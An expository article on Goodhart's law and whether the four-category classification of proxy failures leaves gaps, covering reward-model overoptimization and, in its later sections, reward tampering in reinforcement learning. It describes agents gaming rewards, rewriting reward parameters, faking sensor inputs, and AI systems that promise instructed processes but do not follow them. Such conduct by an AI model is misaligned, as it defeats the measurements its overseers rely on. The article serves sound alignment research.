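# Proxy failures said to be missing from the four-way Goodhart classification

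## Goodhart's law and the four categories

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number that tracks something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they use the number to guide decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy. Writers on education, health care, management and machine learning have since reported similar problems in their own fields, though not always the same one. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the online post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that the law covers several distinct mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then developed these into four categories: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Whether the list leaves anything out depends on what each category covers.

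A car dealership might pay its salespeople a bonus based on how many cars they sell each month. The owner wants profit, but profit is hard to credit to one person in one month. Cars are easy to count, and in past years the people who sold the most cars also made the dealership the most money. The bonus also gives a salesperson who is two cars short on the last day of the month a reason to sell two cars at a loss, so sales can rise while profit falls. Profit is the *goal* (G), which is what the person in charge wants. The number of cars sold is the *proxy* or *metric* (M), the measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. *Optimization pressure* is whatever pushes the proxy upward, such as the bonus, selecting high scorers, or acting directly on the score. The owner, who uses the proxy to pursue the goal, is the *regulator*, and the salespeople, whom the owner rewards based on the proxy,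 are *agents*.

### From monetary targets to a general law

Goodhart's own case came from British monetary policy. In 1971 the authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984, a reprint of the 1975 paper) calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". His encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) explains the wider background. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation increasingly adopted targets for the quantity of money as a manageable step towards that goal. Each country chose the definition of "money" that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for whichever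 definition the authorities had targeted.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, not deeper analysis. The entry gives two explanations in hindsight. The first is that people subject to a policy change their behaviour to suit the new target. This is also the core of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics against predicting the effects of a new policy from data gathered under an old one. The second is that the authorities want to show they have met the target they announced, so they may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice.

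The best-known wording of the law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more students and universities come to expect it, the less it distinguishes between students.

The two statements are similar but not equivalent. Goodhart's is about a regularity between two quantities that breaks down when someone uses it for control, while Strathern's is about the quality of a measure. If every student really learned enough to earn an upper second, the grade would no longer distinguish between them, even though nothing had gone wrong with their learning. Arguments about what counts as a Goodhart effect often depend on such differences, so it matters that Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their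 own definition.

### The definition and the formal setting

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as when "optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimizer's intended goal and the proxy used for it. Someone or something must be optimizing, so a proxy that becomes unreliable without being optimized does not count. The optimization must cause the breakdown, not merely coincide with it. The proxy must also have had some relationship to the goal, which excludes a number that never had anything to do with it, however misleading that number is. Because the goal is whatever the optimizer intends, the definition assumes that the optimizer intends something reasonably definite.

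A system has a set S of possible states s. The goal G(s) is a real number giving the state's true worth to the regulator. The regulator does not know enough to act on G(s), so it acts only on a proxy M(s), which is also a number. In the simplest case, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states for which M(s) ≥ c. Raising c increases the optimization pressure. For example, a basketball scout might invite everyone who is at least a certain height. Each state is then a possible recruit, G is basketball ability, and M is height.

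Manheim and Garrabrant treat this cutoff as one of several forms of selection. Evolution, for example, makes some states more probable than others without ruling any out. They also consider only a single metric, and note in a footnote that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". Selecting states by a single metric is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require the regulator to act on the world as well as choose among the states it offers, and adversarial effects require a second party.

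### Regressional: selecting for the noise

States with a high proxy score tend to have both a high goal value and a large gap between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is normally distributed noise. Suppose G and X are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has variance 2, of which G contributes half. In this case, the expected value of G at a given score is the score times G's share of the variance. A state that scores M = 4 therefore has an expected G of 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2, and noise accounts for the other 2 on average.

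If the regulator sets c = 4, the surviving states average about 4.4 on the proxy and 2.2 on the goal. The correlation between proxy and goal drops from about 0.71 across all states to about 0.27 among the survivors. That drop is the "collapse" in this category, and it is mild. Halving the proxy score estimates the goal as well at 4 as it does at 1, and states with higher scores still tend to do better on the goal. Garrabrant accordingly calls this by far the most benign of the four effects, though also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. His example is again height, which helps in basketball. But the best player he had in mind was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

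A regulator who knows the shape of the noise can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a case where the correction does more than lower expectations. Suppose the goal has variance 1, and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10 with even odds. Anyone who picks the highest raw score will choose only from the options that had 10 added. But a score of −9 almost certainly means a goal value of 1 with 10 subtracted, so the regulator can undo the shift and recover the goal almost exactly. However, such estimates are often too hard to compute, and they can be trusted only if the regulator's assumptions about the world include the truth.

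The mildness also depends on the noise being normally distributed. If noise produces huge values much more often than the goal does, the top scorers mostly owe their scores to noise, and selecting harder can push their expected goal value down towards the average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on limits to optimization in general-purpose AI, states that avoiding what it calls "strong Goodhart" requires the proxy's error to have a thinner tail than the goal.

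### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Selection can also push a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal does not hold. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A basketball scout who selected hard enough on height alone would end up with a man who could barely play.

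Garrabrant also gives an abstract version, in which the proxy and the goal are both normally distributed and positively correlated. Points outside a large circle around the origin are discarded, to represent a limit on what is possible. If we draw a few points and select the one with the highest proxy value, it will probably do well on the goal too. If we draw more, the selected point improves on both. If we draw an enormous number, the selected point is at the edge of the circle where the proxy reaches its maximum and the goal is back at zero. Without the boundary, the proxy and the goal would have kept rising together, with only the regressional shortfall between them.

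Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart in two. In *model insufficiency*, the regulator has learned an approximation that works well enough in the observed range but poorly outside it. Someone who fits a simple curve to data may leave out higher-order terms because they are tiny there, and selection then moves to where they are large. In a *change of regime*, even a correct account of the observed range fails to carry over, because the relationship between the metric M and the goal G changes past some point a. Their model is G = M + x up to a, and G = M + y beyond it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind and wind damage at the top of the scale. Another is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

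Extremal failures give little warning. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a proxy may show no problems under weak optimization. It can then fail suddenly as optimization gets stronger.

### Causal: acting on the proxy

In the causal category, the proxy and the goal correlate, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal because the proxy does not cause it. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. He distinguishes this category from the other three by testing whether the problem disappears when the regulator only samples situations where the proxy is already high, instead of raising it. Someone who picks good basketball players out of a crowd will get a group taller than average, regardless of the direction of causation.

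The Manheim and Garrabrant paper distinguishes three places where a regulator can intervene:

- *Shared cause.* Something drives both goal and metric, and the regulator pushes on it. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both, but the remaining link between them rests on other factors and is probably weaker.
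- *Intermediary.* The goal affects the metric through something in between, and the regulator fixes the thing in between. A hotel's cleanliness might affect its ratings through the mood of its guests. If the manager guarantees a good mood with free drinks, the ratings go up and no longer carry information about the cleaning.
- *Metric manipulation.* The regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who simply changes the grades. Learning stays where it was.

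A proxy can fail even when nobody is mistaken about causes. A planner may understand how wind speed varies across a region and still build so many windmills there that they slow the wind. The earlier relationship was real, but the planner's own action ended it. Still, Manheim and Garrabrant attribute most of these failures to missing or mistaken causal knowledge, or to a lack of foresight.

### Adversarial: another party's purposes

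Aspiring professional players might lie about their height. Here an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and *Embedded Agency* describes it as what most people have in mind when they cite the law.

In the family that Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial misalignment*, an agent with its own goals exploits the regulator's known metric. They connect it to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that using an indicator to make decisions attracts attempts to corrupt it. In their model, the regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is noise. The agent knows this metric and selects first, on M_A = G_A × X, the product of its own goal and the same noise. If X averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across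 all states. But the regulator favours states with a high M_R, which tend to have a high X. When X is large and positive, a high product means a high G_A, so the regulator's selection tends to pick states that serve the agent's goal from those the agent has selected.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from electricity markets. Some grids set production and prices with an optimization program whose criteria are public. An owner of power plants or lines can time maintenance so that the program sets prices in the owner's favour, as Enron legally did.

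The other family is the *cobra effect*. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In this family, the regulator changes what the agent wants by attaching a reward to the metric, as with the dealership's bonus. In the normal form, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored, such as cobra farming, and manipulates it. In the non-causal form, the agent only selects, for instance by seeking out cases that already score well, and this causes a regressional or extremal failure for the regulator.

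Adversarial effects thus work through the same mechanisms as regressional, extremal and causal ones, but are classified by who breaks the relationship between proxy and goal rather than by how it breaks. Altering grades is a causal case when a teacher does it while acting as the regulator, and an adversarial one when the teacher does it to earn a bonus from the ministry.

### What "missing" can mean

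Both founding texts leave room for more than four mechanisms. Garrabrant proposed "(at least) four", and Manheim and Garrabrant repeated the qualification, adding that the adversarial category in particular had further dynamics worth exploring. They also warned that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed, since nobody had formally laid out the original terms. Demski and Garrabrant kept the "(at least)" a year later. They could see an AI system seizing control of the source of its own reward as either extremal or causal, and left open whether it was one of the four "or a fifth, or something all its own".

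Manheim is less guarded in his solo paper. He lists the failures that a single optimizer can run into (regressional, the two extremal forms, and causal) and refers to "the completeness of the above categorization". The phrase opens a sentence about something else and he gives no proof, so it is weak support for a claim that nothing is missing. But it shows that one of the classification's two originators has, at least once, written as if the single-agent part of the list were complete.

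Five possible gaps in the classification come up in related literatures: tampering with the measurement channel, feedback from measurement onto the population measured, drift in what a metric refers to, proxies that were never valid, and failures in combining several metrics. Calling one of these "missing" could mean quite different things.

Calling a failure missing from the classification could mean that it satisfies the definition of Goodhart's law but fits none of the four categories. Optimization would have broken a real relationship between the proxy and the goal, but no description in terms of noise, extremes, intervention or adversaries would fit. Only a case like this would show that the list is incomplete by its own standard. Such a case is hard to establish because the categories name mechanisms, and people mostly observe symptoms. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a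 survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, treats the four as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". A score that rises while quality stalls does not identify a category without evidence of the selection, extrapolation, intervention or adversary behind it. By the same reasoning, that symptom alone cannot establish a fifth category.

A failure may also be missing because the definition itself excludes it. In that case the list is not at fault, though the failure may still be a serious problem for people who rely on metrics. Manheim makes such exclusions in the multi-agent setting. One is a feedback loop in which a crime-prediction system sends police to certain districts, they find more crime there, and their findings go back into the training data. He sets such loops aside because they may involve overoptimization "only indirectly". He also excludes systems that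 pick up bias from their training data, which he calls more basic failures of design. It is a separate question whether such exclusions are reasonable or show that the definition is too narrow, and the four categories can't settle it.

Finally, a failure may fit one of the four categories, but the category may be too broad to be useful. The categories are useful largely because they suggest remedies. Garrabrant recommends tighter proxies against regressional effects, stopping short of extreme scores against extremal ones, sampling instead of intervening against causal ones, and perhaps secrecy about the metric against human adversaries. When cases in one category need different remedies, the category is worth dividing even if it describes them all correctly. Manheim's paper sets a precedent with *accidental steering*, a multi-agent failure in which several parties each push a system by a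 safe amount and together push it past a threshold. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions may each watch their own catch while the whole stock collapses. This can be classified as extremal, change of regime, but that label doesn't show that the fleets need to coordinate their catches.

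## The case that four categories are enough, or too many

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, they paid one cent per tail instead. Residents delivered thousands of tails, and people soon noticed live, tailless rats around the city, perhaps left alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) begins its cross-disciplinary theory of proxy failure with this episode. The mechanism is the same as in the cobra story, so the episode doesn't call for a fifth category.

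The simplest reason to resist new categories is that the existing four classify failures by how the relationship between proxy and goal breaks, not by where it breaks or who suffers from it. A failure in a hospital or in a language model's training needs a new category only if the relationship breaks in a new way.

Manheim and Garrabrant make some reductions of this kind themselves. They use existing categories to classify the mistakes of regulators who misjudge the causes in a system but only select, without intervening. In one case, the metric has an extra cause X that the regulator ignores, so the metric is normally distributed around X + G. If X has the distribution the regulator assumed for the error, it adds noise and worsens the regressional effect. If X has some other distribution, the failure is model insufficiency. If X contains a nonlinearity, the failure is a change of regime.

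The definitions are also broad. The change-of-regime model does not restrict where the relationship between M and G changes, by how much, or why. The adversarial category is even broader, since it includes all the other mechanisms whenever another agent triggers them.

This width supports something close to an argument that the four categories are complete. Suppose optimization has broken a relationship between proxy and goal. If the regulator only chose among existing states, then either the old relationship still holds among the chosen states and noise explains the shortfall (regressional), or it does not hold there (extremal). If the regulator changed the states, the failure is causal. If someone else changed or preselected them, the failure is adversarial. This argument does not appear in the 2018 paper. Its weakness is that the adversarial category requires an agent whose goals differ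 from the regulator's, so a well-meaning third party who breaks the relationship has no obvious place. Still, anyone who proposes a fifth category has to explain where this sorting goes wrong.

### From four categories to one mechanism

John and colleagues go further, arguing in an appendix that all four categories follow from a single mechanism. They first group the categories into pairs.

They identify the regressional effect with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to fall short of that estimate. The extremal effect is then "arguably a generalized version" of the same thing for nonlinear relations. If the expected goal is graphed against the proxy, normally distributed noise makes the line rise less steeply than the regulator hoped, while in an extremal case the line bends and may turn down. In both cases the relation between proxy and goal has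 stayed the same, and the regulator has misjudged it.

In causal and adversarial cases, the distribution of the proxy or goal shifts because the optimizer pushes the proxy up itself or the incentive leads other agents to push it up. John and colleagues regard adversarial effects as a special case of causal ones, in which it is easier to assign distinct goals to the regulator and the agent. That leaves two classes. In *inferential Goodhart*, the distributions and causal links stay fixed, and the optimizer moves to a region of the data where its approximation is worse. In *control Goodhart*, the optimization alters the distributions.

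The last step merges these two. According to the appendix, inference is of minor interest unless it leads to action, and a robot that acts on a faulty inference causes the measure to become worse. The inferential description also leaves out the causes of noise and nonlinearity, which are factors that affect the proxy and the goal unequally.

The remaining mechanism requires two conditions. A regulator must give feedback based on the proxy, with consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that some actions affect the proxy and the goal unequally. John and colleagues distinguish causes of the goal alone, of both the goal and the proxy, and of the proxy alone. In Hanoi, blocking up drains might have reduced the number of rats without producing tails, killing rats reduced their number and produced tails, and farming rats produced tails without reducing their number. A bounty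 on tails is meant to encourage killing rats, but it draws effort towards the easiest way of getting tails and away from work such as blocking up drains.

The authors call the four categories an "insightful subcategorization" and do not conclude that anyone should give them up, so the claim that four is too many is an inference from their argument. A key premise of that argument is that the more causally complex a system is, the less likely the best way to raise the proxy is also the best way to serve the goal. They describe this premise as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

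The steps are not equally strong. The first has some independent support. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless for the goal or actively harmful to it. Harm therefore cannot distinguish extremal effects from regressional ones. But they still differ in another way, which Demski and Garrabrant relate to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A regulator can learn from ordinary cases how much noise to allow for, but those cases may contain no information about what happens beyond them.

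Adversarial effects are harder to treat as causal. The appendix describes agents who intervene in the world, but the 2018 definition also covers agents who only select. If a hospital judges a surgeon on survival rates, the surgeon might accept only the healthier patients, without making anyone healthier. One could answer that the surgeon's choice changes which cases the hospital sees, which is a change in the world from the hospital's side. That answer lets adversarial effects count as causal, but it extends "causal" to include selection, which the original category was meant to exclude.

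Merging inference with control seems the weakest step. A basketball scout who signs tall players acts on an imperfect inference, but height will predict ability among next year's recruits as well as it did before. Signing tall players makes height a worse measure only if it affects the population the scout measures. One can still tell the two classes apart by asking, as Garrabrant does, whether the problem goes away when the regulator only samples.

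In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz offers a rival unification that traces every Goodhart problem to mistaken beliefs about a causal diagram running from an intervention to a target to a measurement. The optimizer may be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), about the form of the dependence (function), or about the distribution of the random components (randomness). Each belief may have been false from the start, gone out of date, or been made false by the optimizer's own action. The post presents the scheme as a complete categorization of causes.

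The claim of completeness depends on Mateusz's new definition of a Goodhart failure. A result counts as a failure only if it disappoints the optimizer and the optimizer, on learning this, sees that a different intervention would have been better. By this definition, a regulator who knows the noise exactly and expects the shortfall has not suffered a failure, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable. Their windmill planner, who need not be mistaken about anything, is just as hard to fit under the definition.

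The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* would shorten the list differently, by dropping the regressional category. The post argues that if seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, height is still a good measure, since it was imperfect before and is no worse at the top. Its author concedes that the correlation usually falls within a restricted range, but doubts that Garrabrant meant this. The objection has force under Strathern's wording of the law, but the 2018 definition requires only a collapse in the statistical relationship, and the fall in correlation is enough to meet it.

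None of these arguments shows where the candidates for a fifth category belong. If every proxy failure comes from one mechanism, the candidates do too, but this sets aside the question of whether the list has a gap instead of answering it. That question makes sense only when failures are divided as finely as the four categories divide them.

### Causal effects in reward-model experiments

Researchers have also tried merging two categories in practice. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when optimization pushes such a score too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained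 smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimized against a proxy using either best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which changes the model that writes the answers.

The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning. Here d is the distance between the optimized model and its starting point, defined as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

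Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using the four categories. Regressional effects with normally distributed noise can slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. They therefore treated the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the size of the regressional effect, and attributed β, the term that eventually lowers the score, mostly to extremal effects. They thought their models were too weak to show adversarial effects.

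Gao and colleagues gave causal effects no term of their own and call the causal category a generalization of the regressional one. In their example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then yields longer answers that are no better. They expected this to behave much like a regressional effect in their experiments, but they did not isolate a causal effect and compare the two.

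A small calculation shows how far the expectation holds. Suppose informativeness is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, quality equals informativeness, and length equals informativeness plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Someone who picks an answer of length 2 from a fixed pool can expect a quality of 1. Best-of-n sampling is this kind of selection. The shortfall is regressional, and Manheim and Garrabrant would agree, because they hold that a regulator who overlooks a shared cause but only selects can get regressional or extremal effects, never causal ones. But someone who pads typical answers until they reach length 2, as a model can learn to do through reinforcement learning, can expect a quality of 0.

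Both cases appear as too shallow a slope on a graph of gold score against proxy score, so one term could cover both, but they need different remedies. When a regulator only selects and cannot see informativeness directly, length is useful evidence of it, and a reward model that leaves length out does worse. Rewarding length causes the problem when the language model can pad its answers.

Recent work on reward models mostly no longer merges noise with spurious correlation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a hidden variable that raises both the quality of an answer and its length. The simulated reward model receives a noisy measure of quality and, separately, the length, so the noise and the spurious correlation have different sources. An ordinary reward model learns to give weight to length, so padding an answer raises its reward without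 improving it. A causal adjustment for length reduces that weight to about zero. This was an easy case for the adjustment, because the simulation was set up so that length had no effect on preferences, but reducing noise alone would have been a different remedy.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise gives features such as length and style their own path to the reward and tries to make the reward insensitive to them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also separates causal from spurious attributes, and its analysis assumes extra training answers that each differ from an original in one causal attribute. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) comes closest to the older treatment, writing the reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. But its two-point example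 shows that training on such a reward can lower the true acceptance rate, which the regressional formula in Gao and colleagues rules out.

The 2022 results also count against merging the extremal category into the regressional one. Under reinforcement learning, β shrank as reward models grew, while α hardly changed. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback in k rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k and leave the part that depends on α unchanged. If they are right that α reflects regressional effects and β reflects extremal ones, then larger reward models and fresh feedback reduce extremal effects but do little about regressional ones.

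### Whether breadth is a fault

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, which would drop the regressional category, also finds the adversarial category too broad to be very useful. It adds that the regressional and extremal categories are defined by statistics and the adversarial one by agents. This mix makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap, or that together they cover everything. In the same post, the author softens the complaint about mixed definitions, having come to think that no single formalism fits Goodhart's law, but keeps a version of the complaint about breadth.

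Some of the post's examples differ in ways that the broad "adversarial" category doesn't capture. A reward can have its highest point in the wrong place, so that an agent that fully succeeds does something undesirable. Or the highest point can be right while the slope nearby is wrong. If the tax rate on a person's whole income jumps from 10% to 15% at some threshold, people just below it have a reason to earn no more. One software agent that was being trained to navigate a room learned to walk out of bounds, because ending the episode carried no penalty and staying risked one. The author calls this part of the post half-baked, but the distinction matters because a designer would repair the two faults differently.

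The more general worry behind this is that a category admitting any failure another agent causes, by any route, covers every such failure by definition. Such coverage is easy to achieve and doesn't help anyone predict failures. A list consisting of "things that go wrong by accident" and "things that someone else makes go wrong" would also be complete.

The best reply begins with a comment under the post, evidently by Manheim, since the commenter refers to the paper he wrote with Garrabrant. He says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, every adversarial case also fits one of the other three categories, whose models are fairly narrow. Someone could disprove the claim that these three suffice by finding a relationship that optimization broke in none of the three ways. So if the list is complete, its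 completeness doesn't depend on the breadth of the adversarial category.

Knowing who broke the relationship is useful as well. Noise does not respond when a regulator changes the metric, and an agent does.

This reply seems right about completeness, but it doesn't answer the complaint about usefulness. People who want to repair evaluations have begun to divide the failures in other ways. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites the four categories and then sorts documented cases of reward hacking by which property of the evaluator failed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) separates agents that shift effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers from agents that make their output harder to evaluate. Dividing them this way is useful in practice because a regulator can deal with the first group by evaluating more, though the paper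 offers only conjectures about the second. Both schemes show that "adversarial" is often too coarse a diagnosis to act on, but neither shows that the four categories leave anything out.

### A test for reduction

Wide definitions make it easy to claim that an old category covers a new case, so the claim needs a check. A fair one has three steps:

1. *State the case in the formal terms of the 2018 paper.* Say what the states are, what G and M are, who the regulator is, and who selects or intervenes. M must have had some relationship to G, and optimization must have broken it. A case that fails here is not a Goodhart effect under that definition.
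2. *Find the category whose model produces the failure.* A resemblance to one of the examples is not enough. The equation or causal diagram has to yield the break.
3. *Check that no definition had to stretch.* A regressional effect needs selection that picks up noise along with the goal. A change of regime needs selection on the proxy to carry the system into the region where the relationship differs, and a relationship that merely changed at some point does not qualify. A causal effect needs an action by the regulator, and an adversarial one needs an agent with different goals.

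The Hanoi bounty easily fits one of the four categories. The officials were the regulator, the goal G was a smaller rat population, and the metric M was the number of tails. The officials had not accounted for rat farming as a cause of M, so the case fits the model of the normal cobra effect.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then do not, defines regressional failure too broadly. Nine raters could not reliably tell from a system's text whether it had read a set of files one at a time, as it said it would, or all in one batch. The paper proves that optimizing a reward computed from such text can fail to improve the behaviour, and it classifies this failure as regressional because the correlation "breaks at the optimum". That description fits almost any Goodhart effect. In the regressional model, selecting for a high score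 also selects for noise, whereas here training can raise the score by changing what the system writes while its conduct stays the same. If the text was once a fair guide to the conduct, the case looks closer to metric manipulation, which is causal. The paper's theorem does not depend on the regressional label.

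## Tampering with the measurement channel

Suppose a thermostat's controller must bring its sensor reading to 20 degrees using as little energy as possible. The room is at 15 degrees. Heating the room takes 1 unit of energy per degree, but a small element next to the sensor can warm the sensor alone using 0.2 units per degree. Reaching 20 therefore takes 5 units by heating the room or 1 unit by warming the sensor. The controller warms the sensor, so the display shows 20 while the room stays at 15.

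The owner's goal G is a warm room, and the metric M is the reading. The *measurement channel* is the path from the state of the world to the recorded number. Here it runs through the sensor to the display. *Tampering* means changing the number by acting on that channel instead of on the thing being measured.

Neither noise nor extreme values explains this failure. Until the controller warmed the sensor, the reading matched the room temperature exactly, so there was no noise to select for. A reading of 20 is ordinary, and a lower target would not have helped. At a target of 16, warming the sensor takes 0.2 units and heating the room takes 1, so the room still stays at 15. Making tampering harder does help. If the owner puts several sensors around the room and the controller has to bring all of them to 20, each one adds 0.2 units per degree to what tampering takes. With six sensors, tampering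 takes 1.2 units per degree, more than heating the room, even though none of the sensors is more accurate than the first.

The basic case for treating tampering as its own category is that it corrupts the number between the world and the record, so it can defeat an otherwise sound measure. The researchers who formalized tampering presented it as a problem in reinforcement learning, not as a fifth kind of Goodhart effect. The argument for a separate category therefore uses their work for a purpose they did not intend.

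### Corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that increase it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there. The observed reward is M(s) = C_s(G(s)), where G(s) is the true reward and C_s is a corruption function that can differ from state to state and might leave the reward unchanged in most of them. In one of their examples, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot observes the maximum reward of 1 there, whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew its world from the start.

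Their first result is an impossibility theorem. If any assignment of true rewards and any corruption function are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a state's true reward is 1 − G(s) instead of G(s), and the corruption function undoes this change before applying the original corruption. The two worlds produce identical observations, so an agent behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step. The robot may observe a high reward in the shower and a low one for baking cakes, but it can't rule out that the cake reading is the false one.

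The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that every corruption function is allowed. As the paper acknowledges, this leaves effectively no connection between observed and true reward, so optimization has no relationship to break. The theorem therefore applies to agents that have no reason to trust their rewards to begin with, and it does not show that tampering breaks a good proxy in a new way.

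A second theorem is closer to Goodhart's law. It assumes that only a limited number of states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. There are still sets of possible worlds in which an agent that maximizes observed reward does almost as badly as possible. If 100 states are open to corruption, it can lose 0.99 per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that aims for the true reward and treats what it observes only as evidence can do just as badly. It cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the one that looks best, which may be corrupt.

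The agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so a corrupt state is the only source of information about that state's reward. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which tells an agent in one state about the reward of another, as when a human supervisor evaluates a situation the agent is not in.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. One of these observations could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent could learn about both rewards from each state. If it observes 0 and 1 from both states, those must be the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for that answer to be wrong.

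More generally, suppose at most q states can be corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q observations can be wrong, so the majority is right. In either case, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero over time.

This works because the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for a human evaluator with a consistent bias, who gives the same wrong answer wherever the agent is. In the thermostat example, a person in the room could provide decoupled feedback, since warming the sensor does not make the person feel warmer.

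### Two ways to tamper with a reward

The 2017 framework counts any gap between observed and true reward as corruption, whatever the cause. It includes a boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The designers of that game's reward had rewarded the wrong thing, and nothing interfered with the score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) exclude such "gaming" and study only cases where the agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward.

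*Causal influence diagrams* represent an agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant features of the world as nodes, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can increase its reward by influencing something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. The diagrams can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but they can't prove one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The path that users want runs from a decision, through the part of the world they care about, to the reward. Tampering is possible when another path runs from a decision to the reward without passing through that part.

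The second path can run through the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a reward. In one of the paper's small simulated worlds, the user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out of it. The observed reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where the user intends a = 1 and b = −1. The program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. But the agent can also step on squares that switch a and b between −1 and 1. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives a reward of 3, while the intended reward is −1.

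The agent can also leave the program alone and give it false information. In a second simulated world, the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Warming the thermostat's sensor is likewise tampering with the inputs, while rewriting its software so that it always displays 20 would be tampering with the function.

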